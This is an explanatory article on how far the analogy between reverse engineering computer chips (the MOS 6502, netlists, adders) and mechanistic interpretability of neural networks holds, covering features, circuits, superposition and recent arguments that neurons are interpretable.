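# Reading neural network weights as circuits: how far the comparison with computer chips holds

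## Chips, neural networks and the comparison between them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. A network's builders choose its layout and training procedure. Training then sets the numbers inside the network, often billions of them, and nobody writes down what any of them is for. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes a gap between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it.

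Many researchers in the field call their work reverse engineering, by analogy with how an engineer studies an unfamiliar chip or a program whose source code is missing. The engineer finds the parts, traces the connections and works out what each group of parts computes. This approach seems suited to neural networks because they consist of many simple units with connections of exactly known strength. But the comparison with chips helps only if researchers can say which part of a network corresponds to which part of a chip, and they don't agree on the answer for some of the most important parts.

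### The parts of a chip

A transistor is an electrical switch with three terminals. The voltage at one terminal controls whether current can pass between the other two. John Bardeen, Walter Brattain and William Shockley invented it at Bell Laboratories in 1947. Relays and vacuum tubes already did the same job, but the transistor was much smaller and had no moving parts, according to a University of Vermont page on computer hardware.

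A gate is a small group of transistors that computes one logical function. A NAND gate (short for "not and"), for example, outputs 0 when both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. A high voltage stands for 1 and a low voltage for 0. Two transistors in series connect the output to electrical ground, and each input controls one of them. When both inputs are high, both transistors conduct and the output voltage drops. When either input is low, the path to ground is broken and the supply voltage keeps the output high.

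An engineer can build any logical function from enough NAND gates. Five are enough to add two binary digits. Four produce the sum digit, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and the fifth inverts the output of one of those four to give the carry. Slightly larger adders, which also accept a carry from the previous digit, can be chained together to add whole bytes.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, follow this hierarchy up through the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64. It has 3,510 transistors, all of one physical type. The byte-wide adder belongs to a module called the arithmetic logic unit. The processor also has registers, which hold a byte each, and a decoder, which turns each instruction into signals that switch the other modules on and off. Shared wires, known as a bus, carry data between them. The processor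 repeats one cycle: fetch an instruction, decode it, carry it out. Most computer science students learn this account, which hardly mentions transistors. Jonas and Kording treat the chip as understood at every level, from the silicon layout to the flow of instructions, which is a demanding standard for understanding a neural network.

### The parts of a network

A neuron in an artificial network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant called its bias, and passes the total through a nonlinear function. A weight is a number, fixed by training, that determines how strongly one part of the network affects another.

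*Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*, the opening chapter of the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, describes a neuron simple enough to work through by hand, with two inputs, each with a weight of −2, and a bias of 3. In the perceptron, an early kind of neuron, the nonlinear function is a threshold that outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 if not. Many modern networks instead use ReLU, which leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero.

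| Inputs | Total | Output with a threshold | Output with ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 + 0 + 3 = 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 − 2 + 3 = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | −2 + 0 + 3 = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | −2 − 2 + 3 = −1 | 0 | 0 |

With the threshold, this neuron is a NAND gate. Five copies of it make the two-digit adder, and a large enough network of them can compute anything that a chip's logic can. It is therefore plausible to find logic in a network, though training may or may not produce circuits this tidy.

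The outputs in the ReLU column look less like a gate's. The same weights give an output three times as large for one pair of inputs as for another, and later parts of the network can use that difference. Graded outputs also make training work. If one of the weights changes from −2 to −1.9, the ReLU output moves from 1 to 1.1 when that input alone is on. A threshold neuron's output would either stay the same or flip completely, and a flip can disrupt everything downstream. Because small changes in the weights have small effects, a training procedure can improve a network through many small adjustments, without anyone designing the gates.

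Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs to the next. An activation is a number that the network computes while processing an input, such as the 3 or the 1 in the table. Activations change from one input to another, while the weights stay fixed after training.

*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) compares the 6502's transistors with the roughly 175 billion parameters (weights and biases) of GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 has about fifty million parameters for every transistor in the 6502. The two counts do not measure quite the same thing, though, since a weight is more like a wire than a switch.

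Language models are mostly transformers, an architecture with two further parts that matter here. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which runs from the first layer to the last. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, so that at any depth

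residual stream = the token's starting numbers + everything the layers so far have added.

The other part is the attention head, which moves information from one token's residual stream to another's. For each token, the head computes how much to draw from each token available to it, then adds a mixture of their information in those proportions to the token's stream. The proportions are activations rather than weights, because the head computes them anew for every text. Layers of attention heads usually alternate with layers of ordinary neurons.

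The residual stream can be compared to a bus, but each wire of a bus carries one digit, while no single number in the stream needs to mean anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, mixing all its numbers together, and adjust the weights around it to compensate, and the model would behave exactly as before. The stream also carries the output of far more neurons than it has numbers. A layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has numbers, so halfway through a 50-layer model about a hundred times as many neurons have written to it.

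### Features, circuits and the cat-and-car neuron

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) introduced the word "circuit" to this field in a study of InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as the presence of a wheel. The network usually represents it as a direction in its activations, which means a particular mixture of the neurons in one layer, or in the simplest case a single neuron. The paper defines a circuit as a set of features and the weighted connections that join them in the original network. The circuits it describes often had fewer than a dozen features.

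One example from Olah and colleagues is a neuron that detects cars. It takes its inputs from features in earlier layers and responds to windows at the top of its patch of the image and wheels at the bottom. Anyone who understands such a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing one of its weights. Olah and colleagues emphasized this because it makes claims about circuits falsifiable. They called their general claims about features and circuits deliberately speculative. The definition of a circuit has since broadened. Barez and colleagues allow its nodes to be whole layers of attention heads or neurons as well as features, and its connections to be any flow of information between nodes.

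Some neurons in InceptionV1 are harder to interpret than the car detector. The one labelled 4e:55 responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs. Olah and colleagues checked whether these share some subtle property, and found that the neuron responds separately to whiskers and eyes, to furry legs and to shiny car fronts. A neuron that responds to several seemingly unrelated things is called polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons make connections hard to read. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and there is no way to consider those one at a time.

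An old alternative to the idea of one neuron per meaning is that networks use distributed representations, in which several neurons together represent one thing. Olah (2023) argues in *Distributed Representations* that the term covers two arrangements. In the first, called composition, a network could have one neuron for green and another for square, and represent a green square by activating both. This is easy to read because each neuron still has one meaning. In the second, the network might give every coloured shape its own on-off pattern across four neurons, which allows sixteen patterns, and no single neuron has a meaning by itself.

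The second arrangement is an extreme case of superposition, in which a network is hypothesized to represent more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. This can work as long as features that share neurons seldom occur in the same input.

InceptionV1 appears to contain an example of superposition. One layer after the car detector, the network has no car neuron and spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Barez and colleagues write that superposition is still a hypothesis in large language models, partly because polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks that have more neurons than they need.

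### Wiring, programs and the physics before the transistor

When researchers compare a network with a piece of computing machinery, they may mean any of three quite different jobs.

The most literal comparison is with tracing the wiring of a finished chip. Engineers who do this first extract a netlist, a list of every gate or transistor and what it connects to. *SoK* (2026), a review of two decades of hardware reverse engineering, repeats a common description of such a netlist as a "sea of gates". The engineers then try to recover the higher-level structure that design and manufacturing removed. A network's weights file already contains every connection, so if the comparison holds, only grouping and labelling remain. That would still be a vast amount of work. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) likewise describes reverse engineering a network as decomposing it into components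 and then identifying what each one does. A chip's elementary parts are familiar, and there is a right answer to recover because somebody designed its modules. But it is not clear that a neuron such as 4e:55 is a single part in the way a transistor is. Nobody designed a network's modules either, so there may be no right answer of the kind a chip has.

Another comparison is with reading a compiled program. Elhage and colleagues used it in 2021, and Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) matches the parts of a network to the parts of a computer running a program. A compiled program, or binary, is the string of machine instructions left after a compiler has translated the source code and, usually, discarded the variable names. In Olah's scheme, the weights are the binary, the activations are the computer's memory, and a variable corresponds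 to a neuron or a feature direction. The network's architecture corresponds to the processor, which people already understand because they designed it, and the weights are software that runs on it. The 2025 review *Unboxing the Black Box* still introduces the field with this comparison.

Olah draws several expectations from it. The work should be possible, because people can understand a program without trying every input. (A byte-wide adder has 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, but it can be understood as a chain of eight one-bit adders.) The work should also be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large and complicated program, with no fixed recipe and no short answer at the end. And the variables have to be understood before the weights. An instruction such as y = x + 5 is meaningless to a reader who does not know what x and y stand for, and a weight is likewise meaningless until someone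 has interpreted the activations at both ends of it.

The program comparison and the wiring comparison lead to different advice about modules. Someone tracing a chip tries to divide it into modules early on. Olah thinks modules make a program easier to understand but are not what makes it possible. A program written as one giant function would be difficult to understand, but the prospect of one whose memory did not divide into variables with coherent meanings seems to him "terrifying". Polysemantic neurons could put networks in that position. Olah hopes that the nonlinear function, because it acts on each neuron separately, encourages features to line up with neurons, much as a processor that operates on bytes encourages programmers to store one thing per byte. He grants that many neurons do not fit this pattern.

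*The End of the Digital Age Mirrors its Beginning*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares neural network interpretability today with semiconductor physics before the transistor. It recounts how Bell Labs researchers came across a piece of silicon that had cracked as it cooled and now let current through in only one direction, which they had no theory to explain. The cause was traces of impurity, as little as one part of phosphorus in ten million, which the researchers could smell but their instruments could not detect. To make sense of the effect, they had to invent concepts such as the "positive hole", a missing electron that behaves like a positive charge. The essay puts today's interpretability researchers in the same position, except that they can already see every weight and activation and so do not need better instruments.

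If that is the right comparison, careful tracing with today's concepts may achieve little, and progress will depend on a new idea that nobody can schedule. The lack of a settled definition of "feature" gives this gloomier view some support. In his 2022 essay, Olah considers several definitions and finds none fully satisfying, and four years later Barez and colleagues deliberately leave open what mathematical form features take. But researchers did explain the car detector with existing concepts, so those concepts cannot be entirely wrong. Bell Labs also had an advantage that the essay doesn't mention. Ross (1997), in *The Foundation of the Silicon Age*, describes the transistor as the product of basic research with a clear technological goal. The researchers wanted an amplifier, and they could tell whether a device amplified. By contrast, Olah and colleagues conceded in 2020 that interpretability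 had no consensus on what to study, which methods to use or how to judge the results.

### Which part matches which

The table sets the parts side by side. Rows in bold are those where researchers have no agreed match.

| On a chip | In a network | How good is the match? |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage on a wire at one moment | Activation | Good, though activations are graded and a chip's logic treats voltages as 0 or 1 |
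| Register or memory cell | Activations, including the numbers in the residual stream | Fair; a cell has a fixed address, while a feature may be spread over many numbers |
| Bus | Residual stream | Loose; both are shared channels, but a single number in the stream need not mean anything |
| Signals that select where data goes | Attention head | Loose; a head blends several sources and computes the proportions anew for each text |
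| **Wiring, or the program that runs on the chip** | **Weights** | **Not agreed: wiring in one comparison, software in the other** |
| **Transistor, the smallest working part** | **Neuron, feature or piece of the weights** | **Not agreed** |
| **Gate** | **Neuron, in the hand-worked example** | **Not agreed for trained networks, where one neuron may have several unrelated meanings** |
| **Module, such as an adder** | **Circuit** | **Not agreed: definitions differ on what a circuit's parts are** |
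| **The designer's plan** | **Nothing known** | **Not agreed that there is anything to recover** |

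## How engineers read a chip and why it can be read

Engineers read an unfamiliar chip in two stages. The first, netlist extraction, produces a list of the chip's components and the connections between them. The second, specification discovery, works out from that list what the chip does and how it is organized. Since a network's weights file already lists every connection, interpretability mostly resembles specification discovery, which chip engineers have only partly solved.

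### From the package to the netlist

In 2009 Greg James, Barry Silverman and Brian Silverman started a project called Visual6502 to reconstruct the circuit of the MOS 6502 processor. The original paper designs are long gone, according to *The MOS 6502 and the Best Layout Guy in the World*, so the team worked from the chips themselves.

The team stripped off the packaging with sulphuric acid to expose the silicon, then took many overlapping photographs through a microscope and stitched them into a single image. A chip is a stack of layers, and the top ones hide the ones below. The 6502 has metal wires on top, then wires of polysilicon (a conducting form of silicon), then conducting regions in the silicon itself. The team therefore removed the metal and polysilicon, photographed the bottom layer and aligned the new image with the first, according to NESdev Wiki's *Photos of MOS 6502D*.

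The team next had to trace the outline of every wire and region. They spent about two months looking into software to automate this, but according to Visual6502, cleaning up the results took more work than drawing the shapes by hand. A transistor exists wherever a polysilicon wire crosses a conducting region, because the charge on the wire controls whether current can pass underneath. Software could therefore find the transistors by looking for where shapes crossed, and could find the connections in a similar way. James, Silverman and Silverman (2010), in *Visualizing a Classic CPU in Action*, report 8 errors among more than 20,000 components, all of which they caught as they went along.

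The resulting netlist has 3,510 transistors that act as switches. Shirriff (2013), in *The 6502 microprocessor chip*, gives a total of 4,528 because he also counts 1,018 "pull-ups", transistors that behave like resistors. A simulation based on the netlist can run Donkey Kong and Space Invaders, which is good evidence that the netlist is right. Jonas and Kording later used the simulation to try out neuroscience methods on a system people already understood.

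Reading a modern chip takes the same steps but far more work. Torrance and James, in *The State-of-the-Art in IC Reverse Engineering*, recall when engineers taped photographs together and crawled on the floor to label the wires. By the time they wrote, chips had up to 12 layers of metal, and the smallest features were visible only with an electron microscope. A well-equipped laboratory kept over a hundred recipes for stripping layers.

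Identifying gates has become easier because modern digital designs mostly use standard cells, which are ready-made layouts for gates and other small circuits. Software can compare each patch of the image with a library of known cells, and a match identifies a whole gate without anyone having to find its transistors. If the library is unknown, researchers can often build one from patterns that recur in the images.

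Azriel, Speith and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Algorithmic Methods in IC Reverse Engineering*, call netlist extraction well understood, with established techniques across the industry. *SoK*, the 2026 review of hardware reverse engineering, reports more problems with the published methods. Dust can hide a wire, uneven etching can destroy part of a layer, and no published technique is free of errors even on older chips. Of 40 papers that disclosed their chips' feature size, only four covered the generation introduced around 2012, and none covered the latest. Extraction is therefore routine mainly in that engineers agree on the steps and on what a correct result would be, and it can still be slow and expensive.

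### From three transistors to an arithmetic unit

A netlist entry records only which wires meet at a transistor's terminals. An engineer has to work up from these entries to explain how the 6502 adds two numbers.

The first level up is the gate. A NAND gate on this chip takes three transistors. Two are the switches in series described earlier, and the third is a pull-up that keeps the output high unless both switches conduct. If the two switches are connected in parallel instead, either one can pull the output low. That makes a NOR gate, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 0.

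Gates then form a one-bit adder. The usual kind, a full adder, takes one digit from each of the two numbers being added and a carry from the column to its right. It outputs a sum digit and a carry for the column to its left.

| First digit | Second digit | Carry in | Sum | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
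| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The sum is 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1, and the carry is 1 when at least two are. Nine NAND gates can compute both. Four compute whether the two digits differ, four more combine that result with the incoming carry to give the sum, and the ninth produces the outgoing carry. At three transistors per gate, the circuit uses 27 transistors.

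Full adders form a wider adder when each one passes its carry to the next. To add 3 and 1 (0011 and 0001 in binary), the rightmost adder computes 1 + 1, outputs 0 and carries 1. The next computes 1 + 0 plus the carry, and again outputs 0 and carries 1. The third outputs 1, the fourth outputs 0, and the result is 0100, or 4. Eight such stages add two bytes. These stages, gates for other operations, and control signals that choose between the operations make up the arithmetic unit. At that level an engineer can say that the chip adds two bytes without mentioning individual gates.

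Real chips are a little messier than this. An AND gate on a chip like the 6502 is a NAND gate followed by an inverter, and the added inverter makes it slow. NESdev Wiki's *Incrementers and adders* describes how designers save time by inverting the carry at every second stage, so that NAND and NOR gates alternate along the chain. Shirriff's *Reverse-engineering the adder inside the Intel 8086* (2020) reports that this later processor has 16 adder stages that look almost identical, except that a few have extra circuitry to let a carry skip ahead. Someone searching for exact copies of a textbook adder could miss both designs.

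Working upwards also takes knowledge that isn't in the netlist. Shirriff traced a small group of transistors at the top end of the 6502's adder and found that their result is 1 if the leading digits of both numbers are 0 and a carry arrives from the column below, or if both are 1 and no carry arrives. That rule is exact and complete, but it doesn't explain what the circuit is for. Programs often use the leading digit of a byte as a minus sign. Adding 80 and 80 then gives −96 instead of 160, and the circuit sets a flag so the program can detect the error.

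Shirriff could recognize the flag because programmers had known about it for decades. James and colleagues point out that the 6502's instruction set was widely known, but the components that carry it out were not. Much of specification discovery for this chip therefore consisted of matching a circuit to an existing description. It also produced some new knowledge. NESdev Wiki's *MOS 6502* lists, among the project's results, explanations of instructions that the chip executes but does not officially support.

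### Why specification discovery is still hard

*SoK* divides this stage into four steps: splitting the netlist into groups of gates, identifying what each group does, recovering the algorithm that the groups carry out together, and making sense of the algorithm in its context. Most research covers the first two steps. The only published approach to the last step is manual analysis by experts.

One difficulty is that nobody has defined success. A netlist is either right or wrong, but Azriel and colleagues write that the specification of a complex chip "rather resembles a story". Researchers often measure their progress by the share of gates they have assigned to a known module. This can overstate their progress, because arithmetic and memory circuits are regular, easy to find and often account for most of the gates. The control logic, which determines what happens when, looks almost random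 and takes up little space, yet probably holds more of the information an engineer wants.

The modules also have no visible edges. Engineers now write designs in a high-level language, and the software that turns these designs into gates optimizes across module boundaries and discards names. Many methods for recovering the modules cut the netlist where connections are sparse, on the assumption that gates within a module connect mostly to each other. Azriel and colleagues note that nobody has proven this assumption.

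A module can be hard to identify even with the right cut. Comparing its wiring with a library of known circuits fails if the designer built the same function slightly differently. Comparing its behaviour avoids that problem, but the engineer first has to know which wire is which. A byte-wide adder has 16 input wires for its two numbers, and there are about 21 trillion ways to pair them with the 16 inputs of a reference adder. Practical methods use clues to narrow this down. In a sum, for example, the lowest digits can affect every digit above them.

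*SoK* found that progress on these problems has been slow, and that some of the core difficulties researchers described in 1999 are still central. Its reviewers examined 187 papers, of which only 31 claimed to provide code, data or other materials. They reproduced key results from seven, or 4% of the total. The other papers' results may still be correct, but most papers provided nothing to run, and those that did often lacked the necessary test data or scripts. This lack of reproducible work helps explain why researchers keep solving the same problems again. Most of their algorithms also assume a netlist without errors, which extraction from a real chip seldom produces.

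In 2021 Azriel and colleagues wrote that no machine could yet translate a netlist freely into a high-level description. In *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents*, Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu (2026) do this for small circuits. They remove all names from a netlist, cut it into pieces and have language models rewrite each piece as compact code, while a separate program proves that the code behaves exactly like the gates. They count a result as a success only if the final code also eliminates more than 60% of the original logical operations, since a gate-by-gate copy would pass the proof too. Their method succeeded for 17 of 21 model-circuit pairs, compared with 6 when the model received the whole netlist at once. The largest circuit had 4,909 gates, though an earlier version of the method once handled one with 20,794.

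Success depended on how they cut the netlist. Each piece contains a group of related memory cells and all the logic that determines their next values. Efe and colleagues also tried other cuts on two test circuits, including one that gave pieces of similar size, and none worked. Apparently each piece had to compute something complete, not just be small. Researchers who want to split a neural network into components must also choose where to cut, but they agree less about what a complete piece would be.

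The new code was also easier for another AI to understand. On one small circuit, a model correctly answered 44% of questions about the circuit's behaviour when given versions close to the original gates, and more than 80% when given compact versions.

In *HWRE-Bench*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) are more cautious about what such successes mean. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 the layout file of a circuit with about 1,900 gates that computes a function used in transformers. In under ten minutes, the model extracted a netlist and wrote code that matched the circuit on every one of more than 250,000 simulated clock cycles. Zhou and colleagues would not accept this as a test of understanding, because the extracted netlist is already a perfect model of the circuit's behaviour and an agent could have copied it.

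In another of their tasks, an agent received a specification and had to expose eight planted defects in a netlist. With one set of instructions, it spent 33% of its actions analysing the netlist and passed 6 of 9 runs. With a reworded set, it spent only 2% on analysing the netlist and passed 3 of 5, though these are too few runs to show a difference in pass rate. Under the reworded instructions, it mostly wrote its own model from the specification and compared that model with the netlist in simulation. An agent can evidently do useful work on a circuit without reading much of its structure.

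### What makes a chip readable

Despite these difficulties, engineers can read chips by relying on several properties of chips. Trained networks have only some of these properties.

Engineers can read a chip partly because they already know how a transistor behaves. Jonas and Kording say this knowledge helped make the 6502 simulation possible. Neural networks are similar up to a point, since anyone can calculate a neuron's output exactly from its inputs. But a logic gate also has a short description, such as "1 unless both inputs are 1". A neuron with thousands of different weights comes only with its formula, and someone still has to find the short description, if there is one.

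**Clean signals.** Because a gate's output voltage comes from the power supply or from ground, an input that is slightly too low still produces a full 0 or 1. Small disturbances therefore die out at the next gate, and engineers can ignore them. Designers have to work to keep signals clean. For example, some gates in the 8086 store a value as charge on a wire, which might leak away if the clock ran too slowly, so the chip has a minimum clock speed of 2 MHz.

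Networks mostly lack this property. ReLU sets negative totals to zero but passes on every positive one, however small the influences that produced it. A thousand inputs that contribute 0.01 each have the same effect as one input that contributes 10. Researchers therefore can't assume that a weak connection is unimportant. This is probably the most damaging difference from chips for anyone who hopes to trace a network one connection at a time.

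Shirriff (2017) explains in *Reverse-engineering the surprisingly advanced ALU of the 8008 microprocessor* that most 8-bit processors build their arithmetic unit by repeating a one-bit slice eight times. An engineer who understands one slice nearly understands them all. Neural networks reuse weights across their input. A transformer applies the same weights to every token, and an image classifier such as InceptionV1 applies the same feature detectors all over the picture. But the neurons within a layer have different weights even though they have the same form, so understanding one may reveal little about the next.

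**Each part of a chip has few connections.** A transistor has three terminals. The truth table for a two-input gate has four rows, and the one for a full adder has eight. In a large language model, a neuron typically takes input from all of the thousands of numbers in the residual stream. Even if those numbers could only be 0 or 1, a table for just a thousand of them would have too many rows to write down (the number of rows has 302 digits). Researchers can train networks that have fewer connections than ordinary ones.

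**Human design.** People divide a chip into modules that make sense to them, reuse standard solutions and publish datasheets. Torrance and James describe a 12,000-gate chip that encrypted its communications by an unknown method. While organizing the netlist, they noticed a register that held 56 bits, the key length of a widely used cipher called DES. In a simulation, they watched the wires around the register and saw the chip load its keys and carry out DES. The register's size was a useful clue because the designers had followed a public standard.

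A neural network has no designer to divide it into modules. Training might still produce separate modules, but they need not match divisions that people would recognize. Electronic circuits designed by an evolutionary algorithm can also lack recognizable divisions, and at least one relied on physical effects missing from its wiring diagram.

### How experts decide what to read

Experts seldom try to recover a whole system, even one that people designed. Itay Yona, who reverse engineers software and hardware, explained this to the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda in a call mostly about software, which Nanda wrote up as *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*. Yona considers full reconstruction "a massive waste of time". Beginners trace every variable, while experts guess how a programmer would have solved the problem and then look for the few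 facts that would confirm or rule out their guess.

One of his examples is a program that opens compressed images. Decompression multiplies many fractional numbers, which most other code rarely does. If a block of code full of such multiplications receives its data from the part that handles images, it is very likely the decompressor, and the engineer may not need to read it line by line. In another example, the engineer wants to find where Photoshop checks its serial number. A wrong number brings up a warning window, so the engineer pauses the program whenever it opens a window and looks at which code triggered it.

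Nanda was surprised, because he had assumed the aim was to recover the full source code. Yona's approach suited Nanda's own wish to find the parts of a network that matter for a particular task. But Nanda also noted a large difference between the two fields. Programs store images and text in standard formats, so Yona usually knows what the data will look like, whereas much of the work on a network is finding out how it represents anything at all. Researchers also cannot ask themselves what a network's programmer would have done.

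To learn what to look for in a large network, Nanda suggests training a very small one to do the same task, reverse engineering it thoroughly, and then searching the large network for similar patterns. A match would be only a hint, since the large network may do the task differently.

Whether partial reading is enough depends on what the engineer wants to know. It is enough for finding a serial-number check that the engineer knows exists. Azriel and colleagues give a harder case, the search for hardware Trojans, which are malicious circuits hidden in a chip. That search requires a comprehensive account of what the chip does, because a Trojan could be in any part the engineer skipped.

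## The view that a network's own neurons are its components

The neuron is the simplest candidate for a network's smallest working part. Neurons are already listed in the weights file, and the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. A researcher who accepts them as the components can start reading connections at once, as an engineer can with a netlist. *Curve Detectors*, an early article on the image network InceptionV1, argues that people might be able to reverse engineer a network completely if every neuron had a meaning and the connections between neurons formed meaningful circuits. It also acknowledges that not every neuron has a meaning.

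Researchers pursued this idea around 2020, had largely dropped it by 2023, and have recently begun to argue for it again.

### Reading detectors from their weights

InceptionV1 applies each neuron at every position in an image. The connection between two neurons is therefore a small grid of weights, often 5 by 5, with one weight for each relative position. Activity in the earlier neuron at a given relative position excites the later neuron if the weight for that position is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative.

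Olah and colleagues traced the car detector to three neurons in the previous layer, which detect windows, car bodies and wheels. The window neuron excites the car detector at the top of its patch and inhibits it at the bottom. The wheel neuron does the opposite. The car-body neuron excites it, most strongly towards the bottom. These grids of weights imply that wheels in the wrong place inhibit the car detector, which a list of example photographs would not reveal.

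The same team checked a simpler kind of neuron, the curve detector, much more thoroughly. Curve detectors respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, and they come in families in which each neuron responds most strongly to a different orientation. *Curve Detectors* explains that the team started with them because they are a modest step beyond edge detectors, which most researchers already accepted, because artificial curves are easy to draw, and because the neurons are close enough to the input to trace every connection back to it.

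Olah and colleagues first examined the neurons' responses. When they adjusted images to activate a curve detector as strongly as possible, the resulting images contained curves. The photographs that activated it most also contained curves in the expected orientation. As they rotated those photographs, the detector's activation gradually fell and that of the detector for the next orientation rose. Drawn curves also activated the detector, while straight lines and sharp corners had little effect.

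They then looked at the weights and found that a curve detector takes most of its input from cruder curve and line detectors in the layer before. In the grid of weights connecting it to a crude detector of the same orientation, the positive weights lie along a curve and the weights around them are zero or slightly negative, so the neuron in effect checks for a matching piece of curve at each point. Crude detectors of the opposite orientation inhibit it. The pattern of weights rotates with the detector's orientation. In later layers, curve detectors feed into neurons that would be expected to use them, such as detectors for circles and spirals.

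In the most demanding test, Olah and colleagues built a replacement curve detector by setting all its weights by hand, following their explanation, and it behaved much like the original. In a 2021 follow-up, the team described the full version, a small artificial network built from scratch using the algorithm's main ideas. A wrong explanation would probably have produced a network that did something else, so this test is close to the standard that the 6502 netlist met when it ran Donkey Kong.

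Even for curve detectors, the researchers could not explain many of the small weights, and their tests could not rule out that some other, rare stimulus also activates these neurons. The team had picked curve detectors partly because they were easy to study, so success with them was weak evidence about neurons deeper in the network.

### Why most researchers gave neurons up

Deeper in the network, the researchers found polysemantic neurons such as 4e:55, which responds to both cat faces and car fronts. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. The leading explanation was superposition, which would make it hard to read neurons directly. If a network puts unrelated features on one neuron only because they seldom occur together, knowing one of the neuron's meanings does not help identify the others.

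Neurons in language models seemed harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) studied a small one-layer model, and a human rater scored its neurons for interpretability out of 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. Features that a second network learned to extract from the same neurons had a median score of 12.

OpenAI tried to automate the work in the same year. It gave GPT-4 texts marked with the activations of one neuron in an older model, GPT-2 XL, and GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responded to. GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activations on other text from the explanation alone. By the project's most generous measure, about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable.

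Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, list two further reasons why researchers moved away from neurons. Models seemed to represent the same concept differently from layer to layer, and they seemed to spread facts over many neurons. Most interpretability tools now work with learned features or directions in the residual stream.

The 2023 scores are limited as evidence about neurons in general because they came from small or old models and depended on how good the explanations were. A low score could mean that the neuron had no simple meaning, or that it had one that the rater or GPT-4 failed to find.

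### Cammarata's rereading

Nick Cammarata worked on the 2020 circuits, started OpenAI's automated project, and shared the pessimism that followed. In October 2026, by then at the company Goodfire, he argued in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and most of the field had misread the evidence. He calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis.

Cammarata's main new evidence is a retrained InceptionV1. He attributes the original's messy late layers to architectural problems, and says weak interpretability tools made the layers look worse. Designers have since found ways to help deep layers learn better. He reports that when the model is retrained with these changes, at the same size and on the same data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret.

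Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition occurs because a network has too few neurons to keep unrelated features separate, smaller networks should mix more of them. He found that the small networks were as readable as the large ones but drew coarser distinctions. A small network might have one neuron for all cars, while a large one has separate neurons for many kinds of car.

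These results are good evidence that a working image classifier doesn't have to have tangled neurons. They are weaker evidence about the original network, because its architecture was different. Cammarata therefore retrained the original architecture too. Its late layers were still messy, and he followed the least readable neurons he could find as they developed. These seemed to start responding to related features as well, rather than to arbitrary ones. Throughout, Cammarata himself judged what was "easy to interpret", though he has put the retrained network online for others to browse.

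The essay also re-examines the circuit that introduced superposition, in which a car feature appears to spread over several dog neurons. Cammarata and Olah found it in 2019 and thought the network was storing the car feature in the dog neurons so that a later layer could read it out. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. If so, the dog neurons weren't storing the car feature in any useful sense, and their partial response to cars is an ordinary side effect of sharing simpler parts. He never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of no published example.

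He has changed his mind about the cat-and-car neuron as well. According to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026) of *MIT Technology Review*'s report, he now thinks it responds to a V shape that cats and cars have in common. Olah and colleagues had looked for a shared feature in 2020 and found none. The new explanation could be tested by checking whether V shapes that belong to neither a cat nor a car also activate the neuron.

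Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron develops new uses from old ones. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy". It later came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might conclude that it detected two unrelated things.

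He finds this much less worrying than superposition because the meanings are connected, so one meaning is a clue to the next. That makes a neuron easier to label but helps less with reading its connections. If a neuron responds to both "iy" and "do it yourself", a weight leading out of it applies to both, and a researcher still has to work out which one matters for the neuron at the other end.

### What the 90% figure counts

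Cammarata's figures for language models count "neuron poles" rather than neurons. The reason lies in the type of neuron that many current models use, called SwiGLU. A SwiGLU neuron computes two weighted sums of its inputs, known as the gate and the up value, and combines them:

activation = SiLU(gate) × up, where SiLU(x) = x / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero.

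| Gate | Up | SiLU(gate) | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 3.93 | 7.86 |
| 4 | −2 | 3.93 | −7.86 |
| −4 | 2 | −0.07 | −0.14 |
| −4 | −2 | −0.07 | 0.14 |

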